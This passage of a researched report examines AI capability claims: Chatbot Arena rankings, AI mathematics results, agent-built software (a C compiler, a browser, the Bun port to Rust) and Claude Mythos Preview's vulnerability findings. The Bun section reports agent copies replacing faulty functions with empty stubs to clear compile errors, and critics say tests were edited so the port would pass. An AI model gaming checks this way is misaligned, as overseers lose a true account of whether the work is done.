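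Arena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest companies often had several of them. It also objected to the paper's figure of about 9% for open-source models, and gave the share of open models as 40.9%. The paper's 9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the share to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

To test whether this data was useful, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, and GPT-4o chose the better answer. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, were slightly lower with Arena data, at 64.4% for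 the 30% version and 65.9% for the 70% version, compared with 66.5% without it.

The paper describes the change from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. If human voters agreed with GPT-4o, this would equal about 200 points under the rating formula, much more than a developer could gain from lucky scores. Arena objected that the experiment shows nothing about the live ranking because ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes. The researchers point out that ArenaHard's results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's human rankings, but this correlation may be weaker for a model trained on Arena conversations. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the data helps with Arena-style prompts, but weaker evidence of how far a model would climb in the ranking. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

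The paper called private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few companies, and said it had found no private models from universities. Arena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025. Even if every developer had equal access, companies that can afford to build dozens of versions would benefit most.

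### Arena's present rules and funding

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions of an unreleased model anonymously, limited only by the site's capacity. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes unless the developer withdraws the model, then privately gives the developer the result and removes the model. It also gives developers conversation data from these tests. Singh and colleagues had recommended a fixed limit, such as three versions at a time, and permanent publication of every score, but Arena adopted neither recommendation.

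Arena did make other changes. If a developer releases a model after testing it privately, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) dates this label to September 2025. The policy doesn't specify how many votes are enough, though in its 2025 reply Arena had proposed 2,000 when a developer had tested more than ten versions at once. Arena now also lists the models it has retired from voting, and usually gives public models an equal chance of being selected.

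The rule closest to the Maverick case covers models that appear on the leaderboard before their public release. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and release it within two weeks. If the two models differ, Arena removes the score until it can test again. LMArena's September 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025) had no such rule, but Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, includes it.

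Arena has become a large business. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which described the original project, lists the investment firm a16z among its sponsors and Google and Microsoft among its other supporters. CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise* reports that a16z and the University of California's investment office led a $100 million round in May 2025, a month after the Llama 4 dispute. The company raised another $150 million in January 2026. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led a round in October that valued the company at $3.1 billion.

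Arena's revenue comes from paid evaluations for AI developers and other businesses. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with, and *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June. Because Arena earns money from companies it ranks, it has a commercial reason to keep private testing attractive to them. No published evidence shows that payment has changed a rating. Arena has released its ranking code and part of its voting data, which lets outsiders check some of its work. But Singh and colleagues found that the released data left out the votes on private models, which outsiders would need to measure how much a developer gained by choosing its best result.

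## Early mathematics claims: the Olympiad, the Erdős problems and First Proof

The correctness of a mathematical proof, unlike a Chatbot Arena rating, doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Between July 2025 and February 2026, before the much larger claims about the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis, OpenAI announced results on the Olympiad, a school competition; the Erdős problems, a list of old unsolved problems; and First Proof, a set of ten small theorems that mathematicians had proved but not yet published. Google DeepMind also announced an Olympiad result. The Olympiad scores held up, but the Erdős claim was discredited within days, and OpenAI withdrew one of the six First Proof solutions it had first thought correct.

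### The 2025 Olympiad

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved the first five problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, the lowest score that earned a gold medal. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that 67 of the 630 students won gold. Both systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without tools and within the students' time limit. Google's systems had reached silver-medal level in 2024, but experts had to translate the problems into Lean, and the computing took two to three days.

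OpenAI announced its Olympiad score on 19 July. It had not entered the competition officially, and its own panel of three former medallists marked the proofs. Google announced its score on 21 July, after some of the Olympiad's coordinators, who mark the students' work, had graded its proofs. Luong and Lockhart (2025) write in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google's system explored several solutions in parallel and combined them. They add that Google had trained it further on proofs and given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints about Olympiad problems. OpenAI said it had not optimised its model for the Olympiad.

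The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's 35 points and praised the clarity of the proofs. But The Sizzle's *World student math competition disses OpenAI over AI claims* (2025) quotes him saying that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", by which he meant the amount of computing used, any human involvement, and whether anyone could reproduce the results. Google also states in a footnote to its announcement that the coordinators' review did not cover the system or the process.

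This left open how many solutions each system had produced before submitting one. The mathematician Emily Riehl, in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, compared picking the best of several attempts to letting a group of students work separately and hand in only their best answer. Three weeks before the announcements, Myers (2025) had proposed two rules in a forum for Lean users: the coordinators who marked the students' work on a problem should also mark the AI's, and the AI, not its developers, should choose which attempts to submit. OpenAI did not follow the first rule. Neither company said how many attempts its system had made.

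Some coordinators also objected to the phrase "officially graded". In *IMO 2025*, coordinator sragavan99 (2025) called such claims "misrepresentations at best" because consulting a few graders is not the same as going through the full marking process. According to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, representatives of AI companies walked around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to mark proofs on the spot. Students' marks, by contrast, come from confidential marking schemes and discussion among several coordinators. Neither writer named the companies, so these complaints don't show how coordinators marked Google's proofs, though Google, unlike OpenAI, did have an outside grader.

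The scores look sound. Both companies published their proofs, and a commenter on the coordinator's post who checked three of the five problems thought both companies' answers would earn full marks. The significance of the scores is less clear. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the five solved problems required only abilities that existing models had already demonstrated. The sixth problem was much harder, and only 6 of the 630 students got full marks on it.

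The released models of the time did far worse at first. Riehl reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, o3 and two others produced no completely correct solutions in a parallel test. Other researchers then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the same five problems with hints. Some of the apparent gap between the internal and released models may therefore have come from the harness and the prompts.

The companies disagreed about when they were allowed to announce their results. Harmonic, a start-up that also took part, said the Olympiad's board had asked it and the other participating companies to wait until 28 July. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, a blog post by Willison, reproduces the accounts from Google and OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said the board had originally asked all AI labs to wait until independent experts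 had verified the results and the students had received the recognition they deserved. He said Google had since received permission to publish. OpenAI's Noam Brown said that a board member had asked his company to wait until after the award ceremony, and that nobody had requested a later date.

These accounts can all be true. OpenAI was outside the official process, so it may never have received the request that went to Google and Harmonic. According to the coordinator's post, no formal agreement governed how AI companies took part. OpenAI published at about 6 pm Australian time, within an hour of the students receiving their medals, according to sragavan99. This timing may have complied with the request Brown described, but it still drew attention away from the students and put OpenAI two days ahead of Google.

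### Ten Erdős problems with published solutions

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that marks each Erdős problem as open or solved. In October 2025 OpenAI staff were using GPT-5 to look for solutions missing from the site. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the claim grew over three social media posts. The first credited GPT-5 with realising that someone had solved problem 339 twenty years earlier. In the second, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that the model had identified ten problems that were "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

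The first two posts were compatible with a literature search, but "previously unsolved" implied that GPT-5 had solved the problems itself. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had not known about. His site listed a problem as open if he knew of no solution, so a listed problem might already have been solved.

Weil deleted his post. The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers had echoed it. By 20 October, Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) had covered both the claim and Bloom's reply. Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* collected reactions, including one from Hassabis, who called the episode "embarrassing". He and Meta's Yann LeCun worked for OpenAI's competitors, but anyone could check Bloom's correction by looking up the papers.

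GPT-5 had still been useful, because it found ten old solutions that the keeper of the list had missed. Such solutions can be hard to find if a paper uses different terms or proves the result in passing, and finding them can save a mathematician from spending months on a solved problem. If OpenAI's staff had kept to Sellke's wording, the company could have accurately reported a modest success.

### The unit-distance result

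Seven months later, on 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported that an internal model had disproved an Erdős conjecture, and this claim held up. The conjecture concerns a question Erdős asked in 1946: how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart? The four corners of a unit square, for example, give four such pairs. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* reports that Erdős offered $300 for an answer to his conjecture in 1982 and later raised the prize to $500.

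Erdős arranged the points in a square grid and chose the spacing so that a distance occurring in many directions equals one unit. This gives about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs one unit apart, for some constant *c*. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better. OpenAI's model found an infinite family of arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Since δ doesn't shrink, the advantage of these arrangements over the grid eventually grows without limit. According to Summarised Essays' *An OpenAI Model Has Disproved a Central Conjecture in Discrete Geometry* (2026), which condenses OpenAI's post, the mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. With δ this small, the advantage appears only for enormous sets of points, but any fixed δ above zero disproves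 the conjecture.

OpenAI had this result checked before announcing it. According to the same summary, Noga Alon, Tim Gowers, Arul Shankar and Jacob Tsimerman verified the proof. These four, Bloom, Sawin and three others also wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), with a shorter and somewhat more general version of the proof that they had verified themselves. Bloom had exposed the October mistake, so his co-authorship gave readers particular reason to trust that the result was new. According to the paper, the model generated the mathematics in one shot, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the presentation.

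Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes Fields Medalist Gowers calling the solution "a milestone in AI mathematics". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said it was the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself. OpenAI chose the mathematicians who received early access and whose reactions it published, but the proof was public, so other specialists could check it for errors.

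Another team later reported reaching the same central idea with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It used its own harness, Stellar Colosseum, which runs many agents and carries their partial results and failed attempts from one round to the next. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes 15 rounds without internet access, which ended in a 22-page draft. This is the team's claim about its own system. The team also already knew that the conjecture was false, information that OpenAI's model could not have had and that can prevent a long search in the wrong direction.

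### First Proof

The First Proof project tests AI on mathematics that no model can have seen. Eleven mathematicians set it up, and The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) reports that none had ties to AI companies. On 5 February 2026 they published ten lemmas (small theorems used to prove larger ones) from their unpublished research. They kept their proofs encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the problems. The rules barred human mathematical input.

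The organisers first tried public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that these models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only those for problems 9 and 10 were correct. A proof nearly identical to the one for problem 9 turned out to exist already. An archived web page also held a sketch of the proof for problem 1, though the models failed to complete it.

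OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that at least six of them, for problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, had "a high chance of being correct". Mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six. On 20 February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI withdrew its claim for problem 2, citing the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians, but still thought the other five attempts were likely correct. Since the organisers had solved problems 9 and 10 with public models, only the attempts at problems 4, 5 and 6 could still support the claim that OpenAI's internal model could do more.

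The amount of human help is hard to measure. OpenAI said it had run the model "with limited human supervision", but its staff sometimes told the model to retry strategies that had looked promising earlier. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed work between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting. For some problems, people chose the best of a few attempts. The model was still in training, and later versions solved problems that earlier ones had not, so the published proofs came from several versions. OpenAI disclosed all of this itself. Pachocki conceded in The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* that the method "leaves a lot to be desired".

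Other entrants did not obviously do better. Scientific American described most of the outside submissions as convincing nonsense, and several seemed to come from week-long dialogues between people and models. The organisers didn't grade any entries or check how much people had helped, so the February round has no official ranking.

In June, First Proof ran the next round itself, testing four systems on ten new problems with no human help and a 24-hour limit (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Two or three referees graded each anonymous solution. The organisers had tried candidate problems on strong public models and dropped two after the models found a route through existing literature. None of those models had solved any of the ten remaining problems, so the test was deliberately hard for its time.

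Together, the four systems solved seven of the ten problems, counting solutions that needed only minor revisions. The referees often found that the AI had written out routine steps in detail and skipped the hardest ones. On one problem, several solutions copied phrasing and labels from the problem author's earlier paper without citing it. The October claim presented other people's work as new, and a correct proof can do the same if it leaves out its sources.

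In the October 2026 round, OpenAI's released model GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems for $36, according to First Proof (2026). ProofCouncil, a harness from an academic team, solved nine for $1,888 using Astra and other companies' models. By First Proof's count, each result was two problems higher than in June, when OpenAI's entry was GPT-5.5 Pro. Each round used new problems, so some of the gain may reflect differences in difficulty. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations.

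These results make OpenAI's February claim of five proofs more plausible but can't confirm it, because they involved a different model and different problems. Since June, First Proof has admitted only public models and harnesses built on them, so its controls don't cover the internal models behind many of the most striking announcements.

### Graders, novelty checks and corrections

| Claim | Who judged it before publication | Check that it was new | Correction |
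|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Olympiad score | OpenAI's panel of former medallists | New competition problems | None |
| Google's Olympiad score | Olympiad coordinators | New competition problems | None |
| GPT-5 and ten Erdős problems | No known outside reviewer | A website's "open" label | Within days |
| OpenAI's First Proof attempts | Experts who advised OpenAI | Unpublished problems, two with earlier traces online | One of six withdrawn after six days |
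| Unit-distance result | Outside mathematicians | Specialists in the problem | None |

The marks from OpenAI's own panel have held up, so a correct result did not depend on an outside grader. Olympiad problems are relatively easy to judge because they have known solutions and a marking scheme. Research problems leave more room for error. Bloom could reject the October claim quickly because he knew what "open" meant on his own site, but problem 2 required someone to find a flaw in a long argument that experts had already thought likely correct. OpenAI announced both of these research claims before learning of the mistakes from outsiders, but it consulted outsiders before announcing the unit-distance result.

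## Anthropic's C compiler, written by sixteen agents

On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released the code of a C compiler that sixteen copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 had written in two weeks. This let outsiders check the compiler by running it. Within three days, they had confirmed that it could compile large programs correctly, but had also found that it failed on the simplest C program on some machines and that the programs it produced could run hundreds of times slower than they should.

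### Why the Linux kernel is a hard test

Source code becomes processor instructions in four stages, and people often call the whole chain a compiler. A preprocessor pulls in shared files and expands abbreviations, and the compiler proper turns the result into assembly language, a readable form of processor instructions. An assembler then encodes those instructions as numbers, and a linker joins the pieces into one program. The usual choice for Linux is GCC, a free compiler that volunteers and companies have developed since 1987.

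The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an independent test of Anthropic's compiler, describes it as one of the most complex C programs in the world, with millions of lines, extensions specific to GCC and strict rules for how the linker lays out the result. A compiler can also make a mistake without giving an error message. The kernel then builds but doesn't start, and nothing indicates which of its thousands of files is at fault.

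### How the agents worked

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, designed the experiment to find the limits of what the company's models could do. He explains in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that a short script ran each agent in an endless loop. Whenever a session ended, the script started another with the same instructions to break the problem into small pieces, track progress, pick the next piece and keep going. A new session had no memory of the last one, so the agents recorded their progress and failed approaches in shared files.

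Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. To claim a task, it put a text file naming the task in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the software that managed the shared code, forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished a task, it fetched the others' changes, resolved any conflicts, uploaded its own work and deleted its text file. No agent was in charge, although Carlini gave some standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

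Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the other feedback the agents received. He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built well-known open-source programs, and added new tests when he saw the agents making mistakes. He kept the test output short so it wouldn't fill the model's working memory. He also added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of the tests, because agents would otherwise spend hours running them. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he set up automatic checks on each change.

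Sixteen agents could divide hundreds of separate failing tests among themselves, but compiling the kernel was a single task. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had compiled. If it failed, the program moved some of those files over to GCC and tried again. A standard kernel build has about 2,800 C files, so halving the number of possible files each time would find a single faulty one in about 12 rounds. This let different agents work on different files. Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler had compiled both of two particular files, and finding these pairs took a further search.

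### Carlini's results and stated limits

The agents used nearly 2,000 sessions, 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens. The model's computing for this run cost just under $20,000, which doesn't include Carlini's time or his earlier attempts. The agents produced about 100,000 lines of code in the programming language Rust. According to Carlini, the compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors, as well as large programs such as the PostgreSQL database. It passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests, and could compile and run the video game Doom.

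Carlini had set the same task for earlier Claude models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. The comparison with earlier models makes the result more informative than a single success, although he doesn't say how much of the gain came from improvements to his own tests and harness.

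Carlini listed several limits himself:

- An x86 computer starts Linux in an old 16-bit mode, for which Linux allows 32 kilobytes of code. Claude's version came to more than 60, so the compiler hands this part to GCC. ARM and RISC-V don't need it.
- Its own assembler and linker were still "somewhat buggy", and Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration video.
- It couldn't build every project and wasn't a drop-in replacement for a real compiler.
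- Even with all its optimisations on, its output was less efficient than GCC's with all optimisations off.
- The Rust code was reasonable but well below an expert's standard.

He tried hard to fix several of these problems but did not fully succeed, because new features and fixes often broke something else. This candour was unusual for an announcement in a week when, as Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) notes, both Anthropic and OpenAI released tools for running several agents at once.

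### What outsiders found

The first bug report, titled "Hello world does not compile", arrived within hours. On fresh installs of two common versions of Linux, the compiler couldn't find two standard files that even the simplest C program needs. The report drew more than 200 comments, many of them jokes.

*CCC vs GCC* put the compiler through much harder tests. The compiler got through all 2,844 C files in a standard build of Linux 6.9 without an error, but the linker then reported about 40,784 missing references and the build failed. This doesn't necessarily contradict Carlini, whose video relied on GCC's assembler and linker. The tester used GCC only for the 16-bit code and the kernel's hand-written assembly files, so the errors may have come from the compiler's own assembler, which Carlini had called buggy.

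The same tester used both compilers to build SQLite, a widely used database, and ran 42 operations on each version. The two versions gave the same answers, but at very different speeds:

| Operation | GCC, no optimisation | Claude's compiler | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert 100,000 rows | 0.065 s | 0.113 s | 1.7 times |
| Group and sort rows | 1.218 s | 8.39 s | 6.9 times |
| Combine two tables and group | 0.002 s | 52.5 s | 26,235 times |
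| Find rows missing from a second table | 0.047 s | 7,432 s | 158,129 times |
| All 42 operations | 10.3 s | 2 h 6 min | 737 times |

One query accounts for about 98% of the two hours, so the 737-fold slowdown is not typical. Without that query, the slowdown would have been roughly 10 to 15 times. The tester says Claude's compiler keeps moving values between the processor and main memory, which made each step about four times slower, and produces bulkier code, which slowed each step by a further two or three times. Those factors explain a slowdown of about ten times, but not the query's 158,000, because slowing every step tenfold slows the whole query tenfold, however many steps it has. The tester puts the query at about a billion steps, which GCC's version could not have completed in 0.047 seconds. GCC's version must have used a shortcut, such as an index, that Claude's version did not use.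 If so, the extreme slowdown suggests a subtle fault in the compiled database as well as slow code.

*Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* (2026), a second independent test, used small programs. Code from Claude's compiler gave the same results as GCC's on memory layout, function pointers and awkward floating-point cases such as division by negative zero. But to add two numbers, it copied both from the processor to memory and read them back before adding them, whereas optimised GCC code added them in a single instruction. GCC also removed a message that the program could never print, while Claude's compiler left it in.

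The most authoritative reviewer was Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, the main alternative to GCC. Because Anthropic had published the project's full history, he could see that the first major change had already laid out the basic architecture. Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, called the result "a competent textbook implementation", like the early work of a strong undergraduate team, and found nothing new in it. He still considered it a milestone because the agents had kept a large system coherent across many parts. But he thought several design choices served to pass the tests and would not carry over to other programs, and he saw support for this in the reported bugs.

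### Was it built from scratch?

Carlini wrote that the agents had built the compiler "from scratch". The phrase describes the code accurately, since the agents started with no compiler code and used only Rust's standard library. Critics objected that the agents had a great deal of other help.

Some of that help came from Carlini. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a commenter who pointed out that an engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and find a way forward when all sixteen agents got stuck. Carlini had described this work in detail, and human compiler writers also rely on test suites that other people wrote. The experiment is evidence that agents can write a compiler when a skilled engineer builds and maintains the tests, but not that they could do so without one.

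GCC also helped to locate faults, compiled the 16-bit part, and provided the assembler and linker for the demonstration video. When used as a reference, it helped identify which files were at fault but supplied no code, and a human team could have used the same method. The method requires an existing correct compiler. A team building a new kind of program would have nothing to compare it with, so the result is weaker evidence of agents' ability to build one.

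The hardest objection to answer is that the model had trained on existing compilers. Carlini called the project a "clean-room implementation" because the agents had no internet access, but the term usually means that the programmers have never seen the code they are replacing. Lattner wrote that GCC and LLVM were clearly in the training data and that Claude had "effectively translated large swaths of them into Rust". He also mentioned reports that it had reproduced standard files closely resembling existing ones, which raises questions about copyright. But he thought it ridiculous to criticise the model for learning from earlier compilers, since he had learned from GCC himself. Training data can't be the whole explanation, because earlier Claude models had presumably seen much the same compilers and failed at the task.

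Some enthusiasts compared the agents' two weeks with the 37 years people had spent on GCC. InfoQ quotes the software executive Steve Sinofsky's reply that GCC already worked fully in 1987 for the C of that time. Most of the later work went into new versions of the language, new processors and better optimisation, which is where Claude's compiler was weakest.

### Cursor's browser

Three weeks before Carlini's post, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, announced a web browser called FastRender. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, quotes Cursor's account of hundreds of agents writing over a million lines of code. Unlike Carlini's agents, Cursor's agents had a hierarchy. Planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete.

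Cursor's chief executive went further and said the browser's rendering engine was "from-scratch", including the parts that read web pages and run JavaScript. A Hacker News commenter, nindalf, looked at the code's list of outside libraries. Two of them, for reading HTML and CSS, came from Servo, a browser engine started by Mozilla, and a third connected to an existing JavaScript engine. These libraries contradict the claim for the parts they cover. They don't show that the agents borrowed the rest, such as the code that arranges a page on the screen, so nindalf's description of the whole browser as Servo "with extra steps" goes too far.

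nindalf also complained that the code didn't compile. In another discussion, embedding-shape found it full of errors and wondered how anyone had produced the screenshots, and a reader replied that somebody had got it to compile. Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview with the engineer behind the project, mentions that he had run the browser himself. At least one version therefore worked, but Cursor had published code that some readers couldn't build.

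Outsiders could also judge the quality of the code. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) counted over 3 million lines and scored their maintainability at 1.3 out of 5, among the worst 5% of systems the firm sees. The firm sells the tool that produced this score, and acknowledged that Cursor had presented the browser as an experiment rather than a finished product.

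embedding-shape was annoyed enough by the publicity to attempt a browser with a single agent. According to Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, it took three days and 20,000 lines, used no outside Rust libraries, and displayed web pages successfully, with the operating system handling text and images. The two browsers may differ in what they can do, but the comparison shows how little a line count says about an achievement. A system that writes millions of lines may simply be repeating itself.

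### The port of Bun to Rust

Bun is a toolkit for running and testing JavaScript programs, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on it. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. In July 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how Claude had translated the whole program from the programming language Zig to Rust (Sumner, 2026). He reported that he was satisfied with Claude's work, but disclosed at the top that he worked for Anthropic and had used an unreleased version of its model Claude Fable 5.

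Zig programmers have to release memory themselves, and mistakes in this had caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. The agents had 535,496 lines of Zig to translate, and Sumner didn't claim to have built anything from scratch. Bun's existing tests still worked because they were in TypeScript rather than Zig. As Willison remarked about browsers, an existing set of tests is the "cheat code" for projects like these.

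Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, at least two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. The first full attempt to compile the result produced about 16,000 errors. Some copies removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, until Sumner told the reviewers to reject such workarounds.

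The translated version passed all of Bun's tests on every supported system on 14 May, after 11 days. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, though nobody has tested this. He supervised the agents for most of the 11 days.

Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics complained some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner wrote that nobody had skipped or deleted any tests, which doesn't rule out edits. He also listed 19 faults that the port had introduced, all since fixed. Bun's tests make over a million individual checks but didn't catch these faults. One came from a line that looked the same in both languages, but Rust leaves it out of the finished program.

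Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, argued in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that Bun's code had been poor before the port. He had reason to defend Zig, but Sumner didn't blame the language either. If much of the old code was bad, some of the improvement may have come from going through it again rather than from Rust.

Anthropic began shipping the Rust version inside Claude Code on 17 June. Willison (2026) checked his copy in July and found the version number of an unreleased version of Bun. Other users still had no stable release on 27 July, when Lockwood (2026) noted in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that the last one was 11 weeks old. Lockwood added that the $165,000 apparently excluded the cost of the servers running Bun's tests. The number of proposed changes from Bun's bot awaiting a decision had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. According to Piirainen's *Bun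 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, the project had over 5,000 open proposals by mid-August, and Sumner had missed several release dates he had announced.

The stable version came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the agents had passed the tests. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reported over 2,900 fixed issues and up to 35% less memory use, but these figures cover all the work since version 1.3, not just the port. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced another 166 fixes on 10 October. The agents took 11 days to pass the existing tests, but a company planning a similar port should also allow for the three months of further work before Bun's developers were ready to release it to everyone.

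## Claude Mythos Preview, announced but withheld

On 7 April 2026, two months after publishing a compiler that anyone could download and test, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that only selected organisations would get access. It said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Outside tests have since confirmed that the model was a real advance, though an OpenAI model came close to it by May. Anthropic's largest counts of flaws still rely on the model's own estimates.

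### Project Glasswing

Anthropic shared the model through a programme described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). The eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Participants were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source programs. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

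Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic accidentally leaked a blog post about the model two weeks before announcing it.

Anthropic also published a 244-page *System Card* (2026), its first for a model that it was not putting on general sale. In a footnote, the company explains that its decision to withhold Mythos Preview "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", meaning its own rules for handling dangerous models. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits, which are working means of attack, and combine them into a complete attack, and less about its ability to find the flaws.

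### The claims in numbers

The most quoted claim was that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They gave the model a program's source code in an environment without internet access and asked it, in a one-paragraph prompt, to find a vulnerability. Many copies worked at once on different files, and a final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

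Anthropic could describe very few of the flaws, because developers had fixed fewer than 1% of them. Its announcement highlighted three that they had fixed:

- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine remotely.
- A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg sat in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.
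- Several flaws in the Linux kernel, used together, gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

The fixes let outsiders confirm that these flaws existed, but the flaws varied in severity. Carlini and colleagues say the FFmpeg flaw was not critical and would be hard to exploit. They also report that the run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but was one of about a thousand. Together, those runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

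For some of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a hash of its full report, a short code computed from the text that would change if the text did. It promised to publish the report itself within 135 days of telling the software's developers about the flaw. Readers can then use the hash to check that the report is the one Anthropic held in April, but not whether it is correct.

The claim of "thousands" of serious flaws was an extrapolation from 198 of the model's reports that security contractors had reviewed. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* put the small number of reviews in its headline. The reviewed reports may not have been typical, because Anthropic sent its reviewers the ones rated most severe. A random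 sample of 198 would have been large enough for a rough estimate.

Anthropic also compared the model with Claude Opus 4.6, its next-best model:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing 1,507 known flaws (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% |
| Working exploits for a part of Firefox 147 | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Open-source programs taken over completely, from about 7,000 starting points | 0 | 10 |

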